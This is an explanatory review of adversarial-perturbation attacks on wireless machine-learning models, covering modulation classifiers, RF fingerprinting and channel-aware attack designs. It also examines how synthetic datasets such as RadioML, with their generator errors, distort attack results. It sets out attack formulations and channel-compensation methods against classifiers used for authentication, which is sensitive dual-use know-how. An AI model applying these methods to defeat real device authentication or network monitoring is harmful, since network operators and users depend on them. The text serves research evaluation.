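# Synthetic and realistic data in tests of attacks on machine learning for wireless and mobile networks

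## Machine learning in wireless networks and how attacks on it are tested

Wireless and mobile networks use machine learning to recognise signals and devices, predict how radio waves will travel, locate people, run base stations and spot malicious traffic. Engineers used to handle these tasks with fixed rules. As with image classifiers, an attacker can make these models produce a wrong output by adding a small, specially computed disturbance to the input.

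Some researchers test attacks on machine learning in wireless networks by adding a disturbance to the values in a data file, while others transmit the disturbance from a second radio. A disturbance that works in the file may fail over the air, so what a test shows about a working network depends on which parts of that network the test included.

### What the models do

Modulation recognition is probably the most studied target. Modulation is the scheme by which a transmitter encodes bits in a radio wave. QPSK shifts the wave's phase among four values, while 16QAM uses sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude. A receiver that picks up an unknown signal has to identify the scheme before it can extract any bits. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another use, tracing interference. For example, the modulation of a stray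 signal in an aviation band can help identify the equipment that sent it.

Fingerprinting models identify the device rather than the type of signal. Manufacturing leaves each transmitter with slightly different flaws, such as an oscillator that runs slightly off its nominal frequency or an amplifier that slightly distorts the waveform. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat fingerprinting as a lightweight way to authenticate small connected devices in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. For example, a gateway could accept a temperature sensor's readings only if the waveform carries that sensor's known flaws.

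Other models work on the channel, which is everything that changes a signal's strength, phase and timing between transmitter and receiver. A base station with many antennas needs information about the channel to each phone to aim its signal, and a channel predictor can use past measurements to estimate the channel a few milliseconds ahead. The receiver's estimate of the channel is called channel state information (CSI). Walls and bodies reflect radio waves, so CSI also carries information about the surroundings. A Wi-Fi router can use it to detect that someone has walked into a room, and a localisation model can use it to locate a phone on a floor plan.

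Mobile operators also use learned models to control their networks. Open RAN (O-RAN) is a design for mobile networks with open interfaces between their parts. Its near-real-time controller runs control programs called xApps, which often use machine learning. An xApp might detect interference in a cell and instruct the base station to switch to a modulation that tolerates interference better. Intrusion detectors monitor traffic further from the radio, using statistics for each connection such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets. They raise an alarm when, for example, thousands of hijacked cameras start flooding one server.

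### Signals, noise and perturbations

A receiver records a radio signal as I/Q samples, pairs of numbers for the in-phase and quadrature components of the wave. Each pair is a point in a plane, whose distance from the origin gives the amplitude and whose angle gives the phase. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attack a classifier whose input is 128 such pairs, or 256 numbers.

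The recorded signal always contains noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by the noise power, usually given in decibels, where 10 dB means a factor of ten and 20 dB a factor of a hundred. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020) points out that two recordings can both have an SNR of 0 dB while one has many more samples per symbol, which lets a filter average away much of its noise. Comparisons between studies at the same SNR can therefore be misleading.

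A perturbation is the small change that an attacker designs. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, state the attacker's problem in a form that fits most radio attacks. Slightly simplified, it is to

find the smallest δ for which f(Hₜx + Hₐδ + n) ≠ f(Hₜx + n), subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ Pₘₐₓ.

x is the legitimate signal, δ the perturbation as the attacker transmits it, n the receiver's noise and f the label the model outputs. Hₜ is the channel from the legitimate transmitter to the receiver, and Hₐ is the channel from the attacker. The budget Pₘₐₓ caps the perturbation's total power. For a model that outputs a number, such as a position, the condition is instead that the error exceeds some tolerance. Dropping Hₐ gives the easiest case for the attacker, in which the perturbation reaches the model's input exactly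 as designed.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. To find δ, most attack algorithms keep the parameters fixed, compute how the loss depends on the input, and change the input to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the perturbation back within its allowed size. A non-targeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as making every packet appear to come from a trusted device.

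To solve the problem as written, an attacker must know x, but rarely does before the signal is transmitted. A universal perturbation avoids this requirement because it is a single δ meant to work on many inputs. Sadeghi and Larsson construct one by computing the damaging direction for each signal in a sample, stacking these directions in a matrix and extracting its first principal component, which is roughly the direction they have most in common. The attacker can prepare the perturbation in advance, but it must also work when it arrives at an arbitrary moment in the victim's signal.

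Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attack uses the target model's parameters. A black-box attack does not, and commonly relies on a surrogate model that the attacker trains for the same task. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides evasion attacks the same way in its general taxonomy, but wireless researchers have used "black-box" for quite different situations. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, apply it to an attacker who has the whole training dataset. Ma and colleagues use it for an attacker who has neither the data nor the model, and call an attacker with one of the two "grey-box". Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, note that a white-box attacker who attacks over the air must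 also know the channel to the receiver.

The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) compares a perturbation's power with that of the legitimate signal, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) compares it with that of the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson proposed both ratios to measure the size of a perturbation. They are related by PNR = PSR × SNR, or PNR = PSR + SNR in decibels, so at an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation 20 dB below the signal is 10 dB below the noise. Sadeghi and Larsson consider a perturbation more or less imperceptible when its PNR is at most 1.

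Both ratios are hard to interpret unless the place of measurement is stated. Sadeghi and Larsson's ratios apply to the perturbation at the model's input, whereas Kim and colleagues limit the power that the attacker transmits. If an attacker transmits at the same power as the victim, but over a path that loses 20 dB more, the PSR is 0 dB at the transmitting antennas and −20 dB at the receiver.

### From the attacker to the model

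Flowers and colleagues distinguish attacks by where the perturbation enters. In a "direct access" attack, the attacker changes the numbers at the classifier's input, which requires control of the receiver's processing. In a "self protect" attack, the legitimate transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper, so the signal and perturbation leave the same antenna synchronized and cross the same channel. In a "cover" attack, a separate device transmits the perturbation, so nothing keeps it aligned with the signal.

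A perturbation sent from a separate device passes through the most stages before it reaches the receiver. It begins as a list of I/Q values on a computer. The attacker's radio converts these values into a waveform, which the power amplifier distorts because its output is not exactly proportional to its input. The waveform then travels over its own channel, where it weakens with distance, reflections add delayed copies, and its phase changes. The attacker can compensate for some of these effects in advance, but only with an estimate of that channel.

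Unsynchronised clocks are a separate problem for the attacker. The attacker cannot know to the sample when the victim's transmission starts, so the perturbation may arrive early or late. The two oscillators also run at slightly different frequencies, which makes the perturbation's phase rotate relative to the signal. An offset of one per cent of the sample rate, the largest that Flowers and colleagues include in their simulated signals, rotates the phase by more than a full circle within 128 samples. For a radio that takes a million samples a second at 2.4 GHz, that offset is 10 kHz, or about four parts per million of the carrier frequency, and ordinary crystal oscillators can easily be that far off. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) identifies missing synchronisation and channel effects as the problems specific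 to wireless attacks.

Inside the receiver, filters remove energy outside the expected band and a converter rounds the remaining signal to discrete steps. Software then prepares the model's input. In Ma and colleagues' fingerprinting system, the software locates the packet, corrects the frequency offset, normalises the power and extracts the preamble, the packet's known opening section. They add their perturbation after these steps, directly at the classifier, to represent the worst case. Their formula treats the attacked input as the processed signal plus the processed perturbation. This is exact only if the processing is linear, and normalisation is not linear because it divides by the power of the combined signal and perturbation. A strong enough perturbation could also make the software misjudge where the packet starts.

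Attacks on CSI need one more conversion because the receiver estimates the channel by comparing known pilot symbols with the symbols that arrive. A radio attacker therefore has to disturb the pilots in a way that produces the intended error in the estimate.

Intrusion detectors use a different chain, in which software computes statistics from packets and passes them to a model. A feature-space attack changes the statistics directly, while a packet-level attack changes the traffic, for example by padding or delaying packets. The distinction matters because the statistics depend on one another. An algorithm that edits a row of features can raise a connection's average packet size while holding its packet count and total bytes fixed, but no real traffic can have that combination of values.

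### The kinds of evidence

Researchers test attacks at different points in these chains. Wong and colleagues argue that synthetic data is a better substitute for real data in radio than in photography, because people design radio signals and the equations that produce a waveform in a real transmitter also produce it in software. The effects of hardware flaws and surroundings are harder to express in equations. Recorded signals include these effects, but collecting and labelling the recordings takes a lot of work. Some researchers combine the two, such as by adding artificial noise to recordings to cover a wider range of SNRs.

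Recordings contain the real channel and hardware effects of the legitimate signal, the Hₜx of the formula. If a researcher then adds the perturbation on a computer, the attacker's part, Hₐδ, is only calculated. Emulation can make this part more realistic. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes emulation as real radios making real transmissions over virtual channels, which lets an experimenter repeat the same fading and delay at will. Over-the-air tests use real channels as well as real radios, typically in a fixed setting.

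| Kind of test | Where the perturbation enters | What the test reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signal dataset | Model input | Modulated signals, noise and the distortions written into the generator | The attacker's radio, channel and clock; most receiver processing |
| Simulated channel | Start of a computed channel | Loss, fading and delay under a channel model; clock offsets if programmed | Unmodelled hardware effects; the features of a particular site |
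| Ray tracing or digital twin | Start of a channel computed for one site | Radio paths around that site's buildings | Objects and materials missing from the 3D model; hardware, unless measured |
| Trace-driven test | Recorded signals or channels, by calculation | Real signals or channels from past measurements | The attacker's transmission; the receiver's reaction to the mixture |
| Channel emulator | Attacker's radio, through cables | Real radio hardware under a repeatable channel | Antennas in real surroundings; uncontrolled interference |
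| Over-the-air test | Attacker's antenna | Hardware, clocks and channel acting together | Other places and conditions; often the rest of the network |
| Mobile-network testbed | Radio signal, or data on its way to an xApp | Effects of a wrong output on connected users | Commercial scale and traffic; an operator's safeguards |
| Synthetic or recorded traffic | Flow statistics or packets | Traffic patterns of the network behind the dataset | Live responses to altered traffic; in feature-space tests, the packets themselves |

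Tests that leave out the attacker's channel and clock generally overstate how well the attack works. But an experiment with one weak, badly placed transmitter may understate the danger from an attacker who can move closer or, as Flowers and colleagues mention, point a directional antenna at the receiver.

### What counts as success

Most studies report whether the model errs, but they define this measure in different ways. Ma and colleagues define the success rate of a non-targeted attack as the share of attacked signals for which the model's label differs from the true one. By that definition, a classifier with 90% accuracy shows a 10% success rate even without an attack. Kim and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by comparing the model's outputs with and without the perturbation. Tests also need a noise control, in which the experimenter sends random noise of the same power to check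 how many errors come from the perturbation's design and how many from its strength.

A wrong label does not always harm the service. If a monitoring station mislabels one snapshot but averages over many, the error has little effect. If an xApp picks an unsuitable modulation for a cell, users may lose throughput. A strong perturbation can also harm the service through interference alone, without the model playing any part. Bit error rate, the share of bits that the receiver gets wrong, helps to distinguish these cases, but its meaning depends on the attacker's aim. In a self-protect attack, the transmitter is meant to make the eavesdropper's classifier fail while keeping the bit error rate low at the friendly receiver, so the attack fails if that receiver gets a garbled message.

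To carry out such an attack outside the laboratory, an attacker would need enough knowledge of the model, a perturbation ready in time, and enough power at the receiver. Adesina and colleagues add that a wireless attacker generally cannot submit inputs to the victim's model and read the outputs, as is possible with an image classifier behind a public interface, and has to infer them from how the radios behave. A white-box test, which gives direct access to the model, leaves out these obstacles. It can show how fragile a model is in the worst case, but it does not estimate how often an outsider would succeed.

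Writers use the word "transfer" in two senses, which causes confusion. Adesina and colleagues define transferability as the ability of an adversarial example to keep its effect when it passes from one model to another. Sadeghi and Larsson's black-box test uses this kind of transfer, applying a perturbation computed on one neural network to another with a different architecture, with both networks working on the same synthetic dataset. Wong and colleagues also describe attacks that transfer from the digital to the physical environment, which involves a change of setting. A perturbation that fools every model trained on a dataset could still fail against all of them when sent by radio, because it arrives too weak or with its phase scrambled.

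The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference in an attack's success caused only by moving from simulation to real conditions. Measuring it requires testing the attack in both settings with the same model, perturbation and power at the receiver. If the model also changes, a drop in success could come from either the model or the setting.

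## Attacks tested on synthetic signal datasets

Several of the first studies of attacks on modulation classifiers used the same public file of computer-generated signals, RadioML 2016.10a. Researchers can use it to train and attack a classifier on an ordinary computer, without a radio. According to the 2022 survey *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition*, most research on modulation recognition used this file as the benchmark.

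### What the RadioML datasets contain

In *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, O'Shea and West (2016) describe making the signals with GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit for processing radio signals in software. They used the works of Shakespeare as the message for the digital modulations, scrambling the text so that all symbols were equally likely, and an episode of the podcast *Serial* for the analogue ones. RadioML 2016.10a has eight digital modulations, including QPSK and 16QAM, and three analogue ones, including broadcast-style FM.

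The modulated signals then went through a simulated channel, which made the sampling clock drift, shifted the frequency, added delayed and fading copies of the signal, and added noise. O'Shea and West cut random segments of 128 samples from the output and scaled each one to the same energy. They labelled each segment with its modulation and SNR. The dataset has 1,000 segments for each of the 11 modulations at each of 20 SNRs from −20 to 18 dB, 220,000 in total.

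The 2018 version, RadioML 2018.01a, has 24 modulations at 26 SNRs from −20 to 30 dB. Its segments have 1,024 samples, eight times as many as in the earlier version. *RadioLLM* (2025) reports that it contains 2,555,904 examples, 4,096 for each combination of modulation and SNR. DeepSig, the company that distributes both datasets, describes the 2018 version as a mixture of simulated channel effects and over-the-air recordings, so it is not purely synthetic.

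In both versions, the channel effects act only on the legitimate signal. Each stored example corresponds to Hₜx + n in the attacker's problem, which is the signal after its channel plus the receiver's noise. The files contain no second transmitter, so they have no attacker's channel, Hₐ. If a researcher adds a perturbation to a stored example, that perturbation has not passed through a channel.

### The first attacks

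Sadeghi and Larsson attacked VT-CNN2, a small neural network that O'Shea and West had published as an example classifier. They trained it on half of RadioML 2016.10a and tested it on the other half. For each test signal, their white-box algorithm computes a direction for each wrong label that pushes the model towards that label. It then finds the smallest step along each direction that changes the model's output label, and uses the smallest of these steps as the perturbation. At all three SNRs they plotted, perturbations about as strong as the noise made the network misclassify every signal.

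Their universal perturbation, which does not depend on the current signal, needed more power. At a PSR of −10 dB, it roughly halved the network's accuracy. Gaussian noise of the same power did much less damage, so the effect came mostly from the perturbation's design. Computing the perturbation from 50 sample signals took 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier algorithm from image recognition.

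Sadeghi and Larsson then computed a universal perturbation on a different network and shifted it by a random number of samples before adding it to VT-CNN2's inputs. It was almost as harmful as an unshifted perturbation computed on VT-CNN2 itself. They concluded that an attacker does not need access to the target model or synchronisation with the signal.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019) tested whether the weakness extended to other kinds of classifier. They left out the analogue modulations, leaving 160,000 examples in the dataset, and trained nine classifiers. One was a neural network with four hidden layers, and the others used older methods such as nearest neighbours, support vector machines, decision trees and random forests.

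Usama and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches over many steps for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. They computed the perturbations with full access to the neural network, then gave the same altered signals to the other eight classifiers. Accuracy fell clearly for all nine, most visibly at high SNRs, where the classifiers had performed well before the attack. This is evidence that the attack transfers between models trained on the same data. But Usama and colleagues report neither the PSR of their perturbations nor a noise control, so their result does not show how much power the attack needs or how much of the damage random noise would have caused.

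### Perfect delivery and timing

Both studies add the perturbation at the model's input, which gives the attacker advantages over one transmitting by radio. A stored example already includes the receiver's noise, so an attack designed for that example accounts for the exact noise values. In a real receiver, that noise would not exist until the perturbation arrived. Both studies also add each of the 128 perturbation values to the sample it was computed for, with the intended strength and phase.

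Sadeghi and Larsson recognise that it is limiting to assume the attacker knows the input and is synchronised with it, so they tested the shifted universal perturbation. The test is realistic in that they shift the perturbation circularly, with values pushed off the end reappearing at the start. An attacker who transmitted a 128-sample perturbation repeatedly would produce the same result, because any 128 consecutive samples at the receiver would contain a circularly shifted copy. But the test leaves out phase rotation, frequency offset and fading. Kim and colleagues later simulated the attacker's channel and found that perturbations designed without accounting for it lost much of their effect.

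Attacks that use the smallest possible perturbation depend the most on the signal arriving undistorted. They move a signal just past the point where the model's output changes, so a slight distortion can move it back. Flowers and colleagues argue that such attacks become unreliable once the signal passes through a random channel. By the same reasoning, the Carlini–Wagner attack would be unreliable over the air, although Usama and colleagues did not test this.

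Flowers and colleagues tested two of the three cases they distinguish. In the direct-access case, at a PSR of −10 dB, the fast gradient sign method made a network trained on RadioML 2016.10a less accurate than random guessing. Gaussian noise had to be 8 dB stronger, or about six times as powerful, to have the same effect.

In the self-protect case, where the transmitter perturbs its own signal, the eavesdropper's receiver adds errors that the transmitter cannot predict. Flowers and colleagues simulated three of these:

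- **Noise.** One BPSK signal (two phases, one bit per symbol) fooled the classifier when there was no noise. When the noise reached about half the perturbation's power, the classifier was right again on average. Some signals with other modulations stayed misclassified.
- **Timing.** Starting the classifier's window four samples late increased its accuracy on attacked signals by 20% at a PSR of −12 dB. The same shift hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary signals.
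- **Frequency.** An offset of only 0.1% of the sample rate increased accuracy on attacked signals by about 10%, even though the researchers had trained the classifier to tolerate offsets ten times as large.

Flowers and colleagues leave the third case, the unsynchronised cover attack, to future work, so their results apply to a transmitter that hides its own signal, not to an outsider who interferes with someone else's.

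### Whether the message survives

Because a self-protect attack must leave the message readable, Flowers and colleagues measured the friendly receiver's bit error rate as well as the classifier's accuracy. How much hiding the signal raised the bit error rate depended heavily on the modulation.

BPSK was the easiest to protect. At SNRs above 15 dB, a perturbation 4 dB weaker than the signal reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to about zero without noticeably increasing the bit error rate. At 10 dB, the transmitter could use a perturbation 8 dB weaker than the signal and increase its power by about 2 dB to keep the same bit error rate, but the eavesdropper would still recognise the modulation 20% of the time. With QPSK, the transmitter needed about 4 dB more power, or two and a half times as much, to reduce the accuracy below 20%.

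Denser modulations tolerated much less perturbation. With 8PSK, which uses eight phases, perturbations 8 dB below the signal or stronger caused bit errors even without noise. With 16QAM, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal corrupted about 16% of the bits, and one as strong as the signal corrupted about 25%. This is probably because 16QAM's 16 points are close together, so a perturbation large enough to confuse the classifier also moves many symbols nearer to the wrong point. At these strengths, the attack would often harm the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper.

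RadioML cannot provide this kind of result because its files contain the received samples and their labels but not the transmitted bits, which a researcher would need to check the decoded message. Decoding the unperturbed example and using the result as the reference would be a poor substitute, especially at low SNRs, where the decoded bits would already contain errors. The segments are also very short and start at arbitrary points in the signal. Flowers and colleagues give eight samples per symbol for the 2016 dataset, so each example has 16 symbols, or 16 bits for BPSK.

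Flowers and colleagues trained the classifier on RadioML but attacked new signals generated from random bits, so that they could check whether the message survived. They perturbed these signals, passed them through a simulated channel, and sent the result to both the classifier and a demodulator. Sadeghi and Larsson reported no such check, so a fall in accuracy from their perturbation could mean that only the classifier fails or that the message is lost too.

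### Errors in the 2016 generator

The code behind RadioML 2016.10a does not fully implement its intended design. RML22, a later dataset with its own public code, corrects the following errors.

| Part of the signal | Intended | What the 2016 code produces |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | SNRs from −20 to 18 dB | SNRs from −40 to 36 dB |
| Fading | A direct path plus randomly varying reflections | Practically one fixed line-of-sight channel |
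| Frequency offset | Drift of up to 500 Hz | Drift of a few hertz |
| Analogue message | Speech | The near-silent opening of the podcast |
| GFSK, the modulation used in Bluetooth | A realistic modulation index (0.5 in Bluetooth) | An index of about 0.03 |

The noise error comes from confusing power with amplitude. GNU Radio's noise block takes a standard deviation σ, and noise power is σ². For a signal with a power of 1, the correct setting is σ = 10^(−SNR/20). The code uses 10^(−SNR/10), which doubles every SNR in decibels, so examples labelled 10 dB have an actual SNR of 20 dB.

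This could change the interpretation of the first attack results, because Sadeghi and Larsson's PNR depends on the SNR. If they took the SNR from the labels, a perturbation 10 dB below a signal labelled 10 dB would appear as strong as the noise but actually have ten times its power. Their claim that perturbations at the noise level cause complete failure would then be too strong for signals with positive SNR labels. Their comparison with Gaussian noise uses PSR and does not depend on the labels in this way.

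The fading error occurs because the code restarts the channel simulation from the same random seed for each stretch of signal. Each stretch lasts less than half a second, and the simulated channel barely changes in that time. Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022), in *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, also note that all modulations receive the same distortions, so a model could learn to compensate for the shared channel instead of learning what distinguishes the signals. *STF-GCN* (2025) still describes the dataset as a simulation of Rician fading, the intended mixture of a direct path and varying reflections.

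The missing frequency drift also affects what a classifier learns, so one trained only on RadioML could fail in a real receiver even without an attack. At the dataset's sample rate of 200 kHz, a 500 Hz offset would rotate a signal's phase by about 115 degrees over 128 samples, whereas a 3 Hz offset rotates it by less than one degree. Flowers and colleagues had to generate a second dataset to study frequency offsets because those in RadioML were too small.

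RML22 replaces the fixed channel with a standard model of urban reflections and adds realistic offsets and random phase. In its developers' tests, a network trained on RML22 classified 67% of RML22 test signals correctly, compared with 44% for the same network trained on the 2016 data. Part of this gap is expected, because only the first network had trained on the same kind of signals as the test. The comparison shows that the errors in the 2016 data affect what a classifier learns, but it used no recorded signals, so it doesn't show that RML22 represents real receivers well. As in the older datasets, the simulated channel applies only to the legitimate signal.

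Boegner and colleagues conclude that the 2018 dataset has a different limitation, which is that its signals are too simple for modern networks. They trained two sizes of EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks that usually become more accurate as they grow. The smaller network immediately began to overfit, meaning that it learned peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Even after the researchers artificially varied the training signals, the larger network performed no better than the smaller one at any SNR, and both eventually overfitted. Noise could also partly explain why the larger network did no better, since no network can identify a signal that noise completely obscures. The generator for the 2018 dataset is not public, so outside researchers cannot check its code as they did for the 2016 version.

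### Weak and overfitted victims

These flaws matter for attack research because an attack's success depends on the victim as well as on the perturbation. Flowers and colleagues measure a classifier's margin, the score that it gives the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The classifier is right when the margin is positive. For small perturbations, the size needed to change the answer is roughly

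‖δ‖ ≈ margin / ‖gradient of the margin‖,

where the gradient describes how quickly the margin changes with the input. A weak classifier often has small margins, so a small perturbation is enough to fool it. An overfitted classifier may have a steep gradient, with the same result. Both make an attack look more powerful than it would be against a better model.

Overfitting can also hide a network's vulnerability to attack. If a network is very confident about a signal, its loss can be so close to zero that the gradient gives almost no useful direction. A single-step attack may then fail even though a more careful one would succeed, so a low success rate against such a network is weak evidence that it is safe.

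VT-CNN2 was a questionable choice of target because O'Shea and West had optimised it for an earlier version of the dataset and state that they had not tuned it for 2016.10a. Sadeghi and Larsson chose it because its code was public, which made their work easy to repeat, but some of the extreme fragility they found may be peculiar to that network. The results of Usama and colleagues are some evidence against this, since eight quite different classifiers also failed. But all eight learned from the same data, so they could share weaknesses that come from its fixed channel.

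Averaging accuracy over all SNRs in the 2016 dataset makes an attack look weaker. Half of the dataset's SNR labels are below 0 dB, and at the lowest SNRs a classifier can do little better than guess, so an attack cannot reduce its accuracy much further. Reporting accuracy before and after the attack at each SNR avoids this problem.

Results from RadioML's 128-sample examples may also understate the risk to receivers that use longer inputs. Flowers and colleagues trained the same network on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples from a dataset of their own. The longest input gave the best accuracy without an attack, but the worst when the perturbation was less than 15 dB below the signal. A longer input gives the classifier more information, but it also gives the attacker more values to change.

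### Current use and value

DeepSig now keeps the RadioML datasets available for "historical and educational usage" and recommends that researchers create their own datasets from real data. Developers still test new classifiers on the old data, however. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) uses both the 2016 and 2018 versions, and *HFEMCNet* (2026) tests a new network on these two and a larger variant of the 2016 dataset. Both papers propose classifiers rather than attacks, but future attack studies are likely to target such models.

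Some researchers have moved to newer generators. *Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor* (2024) considers an attacker and uses RML22. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Joint Wireless Signal Enhancement and Recognition* (2025) also uses RML22 but does not consider an attacker. Boegner and colleagues offer a larger replacement called Sig53, with 53 signal types and randomly varied distortions. They also released TorchSig, the software that generates it. *TorchSig GRCon2025* (2025) describes version 2.0 of the software, which adds simulated effects of radio hardware.

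Sig53 also includes clean signals without channel effects. An attack researcher could pass these signals and the perturbations through separate channels, then add noise. This would match what a real receiver picks up better than adding a perturbation to an example that already includes channel effects and noise.

The main advantage of a fixed dataset is that different researchers can run attacks on identical signals. O'Shea and West urged everyone to use the same pre-generated file for this reason. However, the file does not split the examples into training and test sets. Sadeghi and Larsson trained on half of it, while Flowers and colleagues held back 30% for testing. A difference of a few percentage points between two studies may therefore come from the split or the training rather than the attack.

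Within a single study, these problems mostly cancel out. If a researcher applies two attack algorithms to the same trained model at the same PSR, the better algorithm should do more damage. The test takes minutes and costs almost nothing, so it is a sensible way to discard weak attacks before setting up a radio. An attack that fails when applied directly to the model's input will probably fail over the air too, because conditions there are rarely better for the attacker, given the same model and signal.

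## Attacks tested through a simulated radio channel

Tests on stored signals leave out the attacker's channel, but researchers can simulate it with a channel model, without a radio. Including the channel changes the results a great deal, though part of the change comes from the model they choose.

### What the channel does to a perturbation

In the attacker's problem, the receiver records

r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n.

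The attacker chooses δ, but the model's input contains Hₐδ. Let g be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the received samples, computed for the signal without an attack. If the channel multiplies each sample by one complex number hⱼ, a small perturbation changes the loss by about

ΔL ≈ Σⱼ |gⱼ| |hⱼ| |δⱼ| cos θⱼ,

where θⱼ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation as it arrives, hⱼδⱼ. In tests on stored signals, Hₐ is the identity, so the attacker can make every θⱼ zero. A radio channel changes both |hⱼ| and θⱼ.

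Attenuation reduces |hⱼ|. If the path halves the perturbation's amplitude, the loss changes half as much, and the attacker needs four times the power to compensate.

Phase rotation is harder to deal with because extra power does not correct it. If the whole perturbation arrives 60 degrees out of phase, its useful component is halved (cos 60° = 0.5), although its strength is unchanged. At 90 degrees the useful component is zero, and beyond that the perturbation pushes the model towards the correct answer. The wavelength at 2.4 GHz is 12.5 cm, so moving the attacker's antenna about 2 cm closer to the receiver rotates the phase by 60 degrees.

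Reflections add delayed copies of the attacker's signal, so each received sample can contain several of the attacker's values. This mixing increases with the sample rate. At RadioML's 200 kHz, radio waves travel 1.5 km between samples, so copies reflected from nearby buildings arrive almost together and act roughly like a single coefficient multiplying the signal. For a Wi-Fi receiver that takes 20 million samples a second, the waves travel only 15 m between samples, and the same reflections would spread the perturbation over several samples.

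A timing error puts each perturbation value on the wrong sample. A frequency offset makes θⱼ grow steadily through the block. If the perturbation has equal energy in all 128 samples and the right phase at the first one, an offset of 0.1% of the sample rate leaves 90% of the useful component, and an offset of 1% leaves 12%.

### Three ways to compensate for the channel

Kim and colleagues attacked the same network as Sadeghi and Larsson, VT-CNN2, again with half of RadioML 2016.10a for training and half for testing. The stored test signals served as the victim's received signals, and the researchers computed a separate channel for the attacker:

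hⱼ = K (d₀/d)^γ ψ fⱼ.

The middle factor is path loss. The researchers place the attacker at ten times the reference distance and set the exponent γ to 2.7 to represent a city. ψ is shadowing, the random loss caused by obstacles, and fⱼ is Rayleigh fading, the random combined effect of many reflections of similar strength. K is 1. The researchers assume that the perturbation arrives synchronised with the signal, so their simulation has no timing errors or frequency offsets.

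*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) described an earlier, shorter version of this experiment with the same channel settings. Both versions are simulations, despite the words "Over-the-Air" in the 2020 title.

Their baseline is Sadeghi and Larsson's white-box attack, which ignores the attacker's channel. At an SNR of 10 dB and a low PNR, the classifier was almost as accurate under this attack as with no attack. The team then designed three attacks for an attacker who knows every hⱼ exactly. Here δ⁰ denotes the perturbation that would be best if there were no channel.

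- **Channel inversion** sends δ⁰ⱼ / hⱼ, scaled to the power limit. The channel cancels the division, so a weaker but undistorted copy of δ⁰ arrives.
- **The maximum-received-power attack** sends hⱼ\*δ⁰ⱼ, also scaled, where hⱼ\* is the complex conjugate of hⱼ. This corrects the phase and puts more power where the channel is strong.
- **The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) attack** sends c hⱼ\*δ⁰ⱼ / (|hⱼ|² + λ), which brings the arriving perturbation as close as possible to c times δ⁰. The power limit determines λ, and the attacker searches for a good value of c.

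Channel inversion did poorly compared with the maximum-received-power attack. To see why, suppose two samples matter equally to the model and have channel coefficients of 1 and 0.1. Inversion has to use 99% of its power on the weak sample to deliver equal amounts to both. The maximum-received-power attack puts 99% into the strong sample and changes the loss about five times as much for the same total power. The MMSE attack behaves like inversion when λ is small and like the maximum-received-power attack when λ is large.

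The name of the maximum-received-power attack is slightly misleading. Multiplying by hⱼ\* maximises the first-order change in loss for a given transmit power. To maximise received power alone, an attacker would put all the power into the single strongest sample. The samples arrive with their phases unaffected by the channel but weighted by |hⱼ|², so the perturbation as a whole has a different shape from δ⁰. Kim and colleagues' description of the perturbation's direction as unaffected by the channel is therefore true only of each sample's phase.

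All three attacks can be targeted or non-targeted. The targeted maximum-received-power attack picks the one of the ten wrong modulations that needs the least power, then transmits the perturbation for it at full power. The non-targeted version builds its perturbation in several steps, recomputing the gradient after each. It did best for most PNRs, probably because it can push the signal in any harmful direction, not just towards one of ten labels.

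### What the attacker knows

Exact knowledge of the channel hⱼ is a strong assumption. An attacker could estimate the channel from the receiver's transmissions, since a radio path is the same in both directions at the same frequency, but this is impossible if the receiver only listens. The white-box attacks also assume that the attacker knows the received signal.

Kim and colleagues relax these assumptions one at a time. An attacker who knows only the channel's distribution simulates many channels from it, computes an attack for each, and sends the first principal component of these attacks, as in Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation.

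| Attacker | Received signal | Attacker's channel | Target model | Result at 10 dB SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum received power | Known | Known exactly | Known | Strongest attack, especially when non-targeted |
| Universal, from 40 collected signals | Unknown | Known exactly | Known | Better than the attacks without exact channel knowledge; better than targeted inversion at high PNR |
| Universal, distribution only | Unknown | Distribution known | Known | Clearly weaker than with the exact channel |
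| Black-box, same architecture | Unknown | Distribution known | Surrogate with different training data | Similar to knowing the model but only the channel's distribution |
| Black-box, one extra layer | Unknown | Distribution known | Surrogate with a different architecture | About as weak as the channel-blind attack at high PNR |
| Channel-blind | Known | Ignored | Known | Close to no attack at low PNR |

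In this simulation, knowledge of the channel mattered more than knowledge of the signal. The researchers also tried replacing the principal component with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses examples and generates new ones. This helped when the attacker knew the channel exactly but made little difference when the attacker knew only its distribution.

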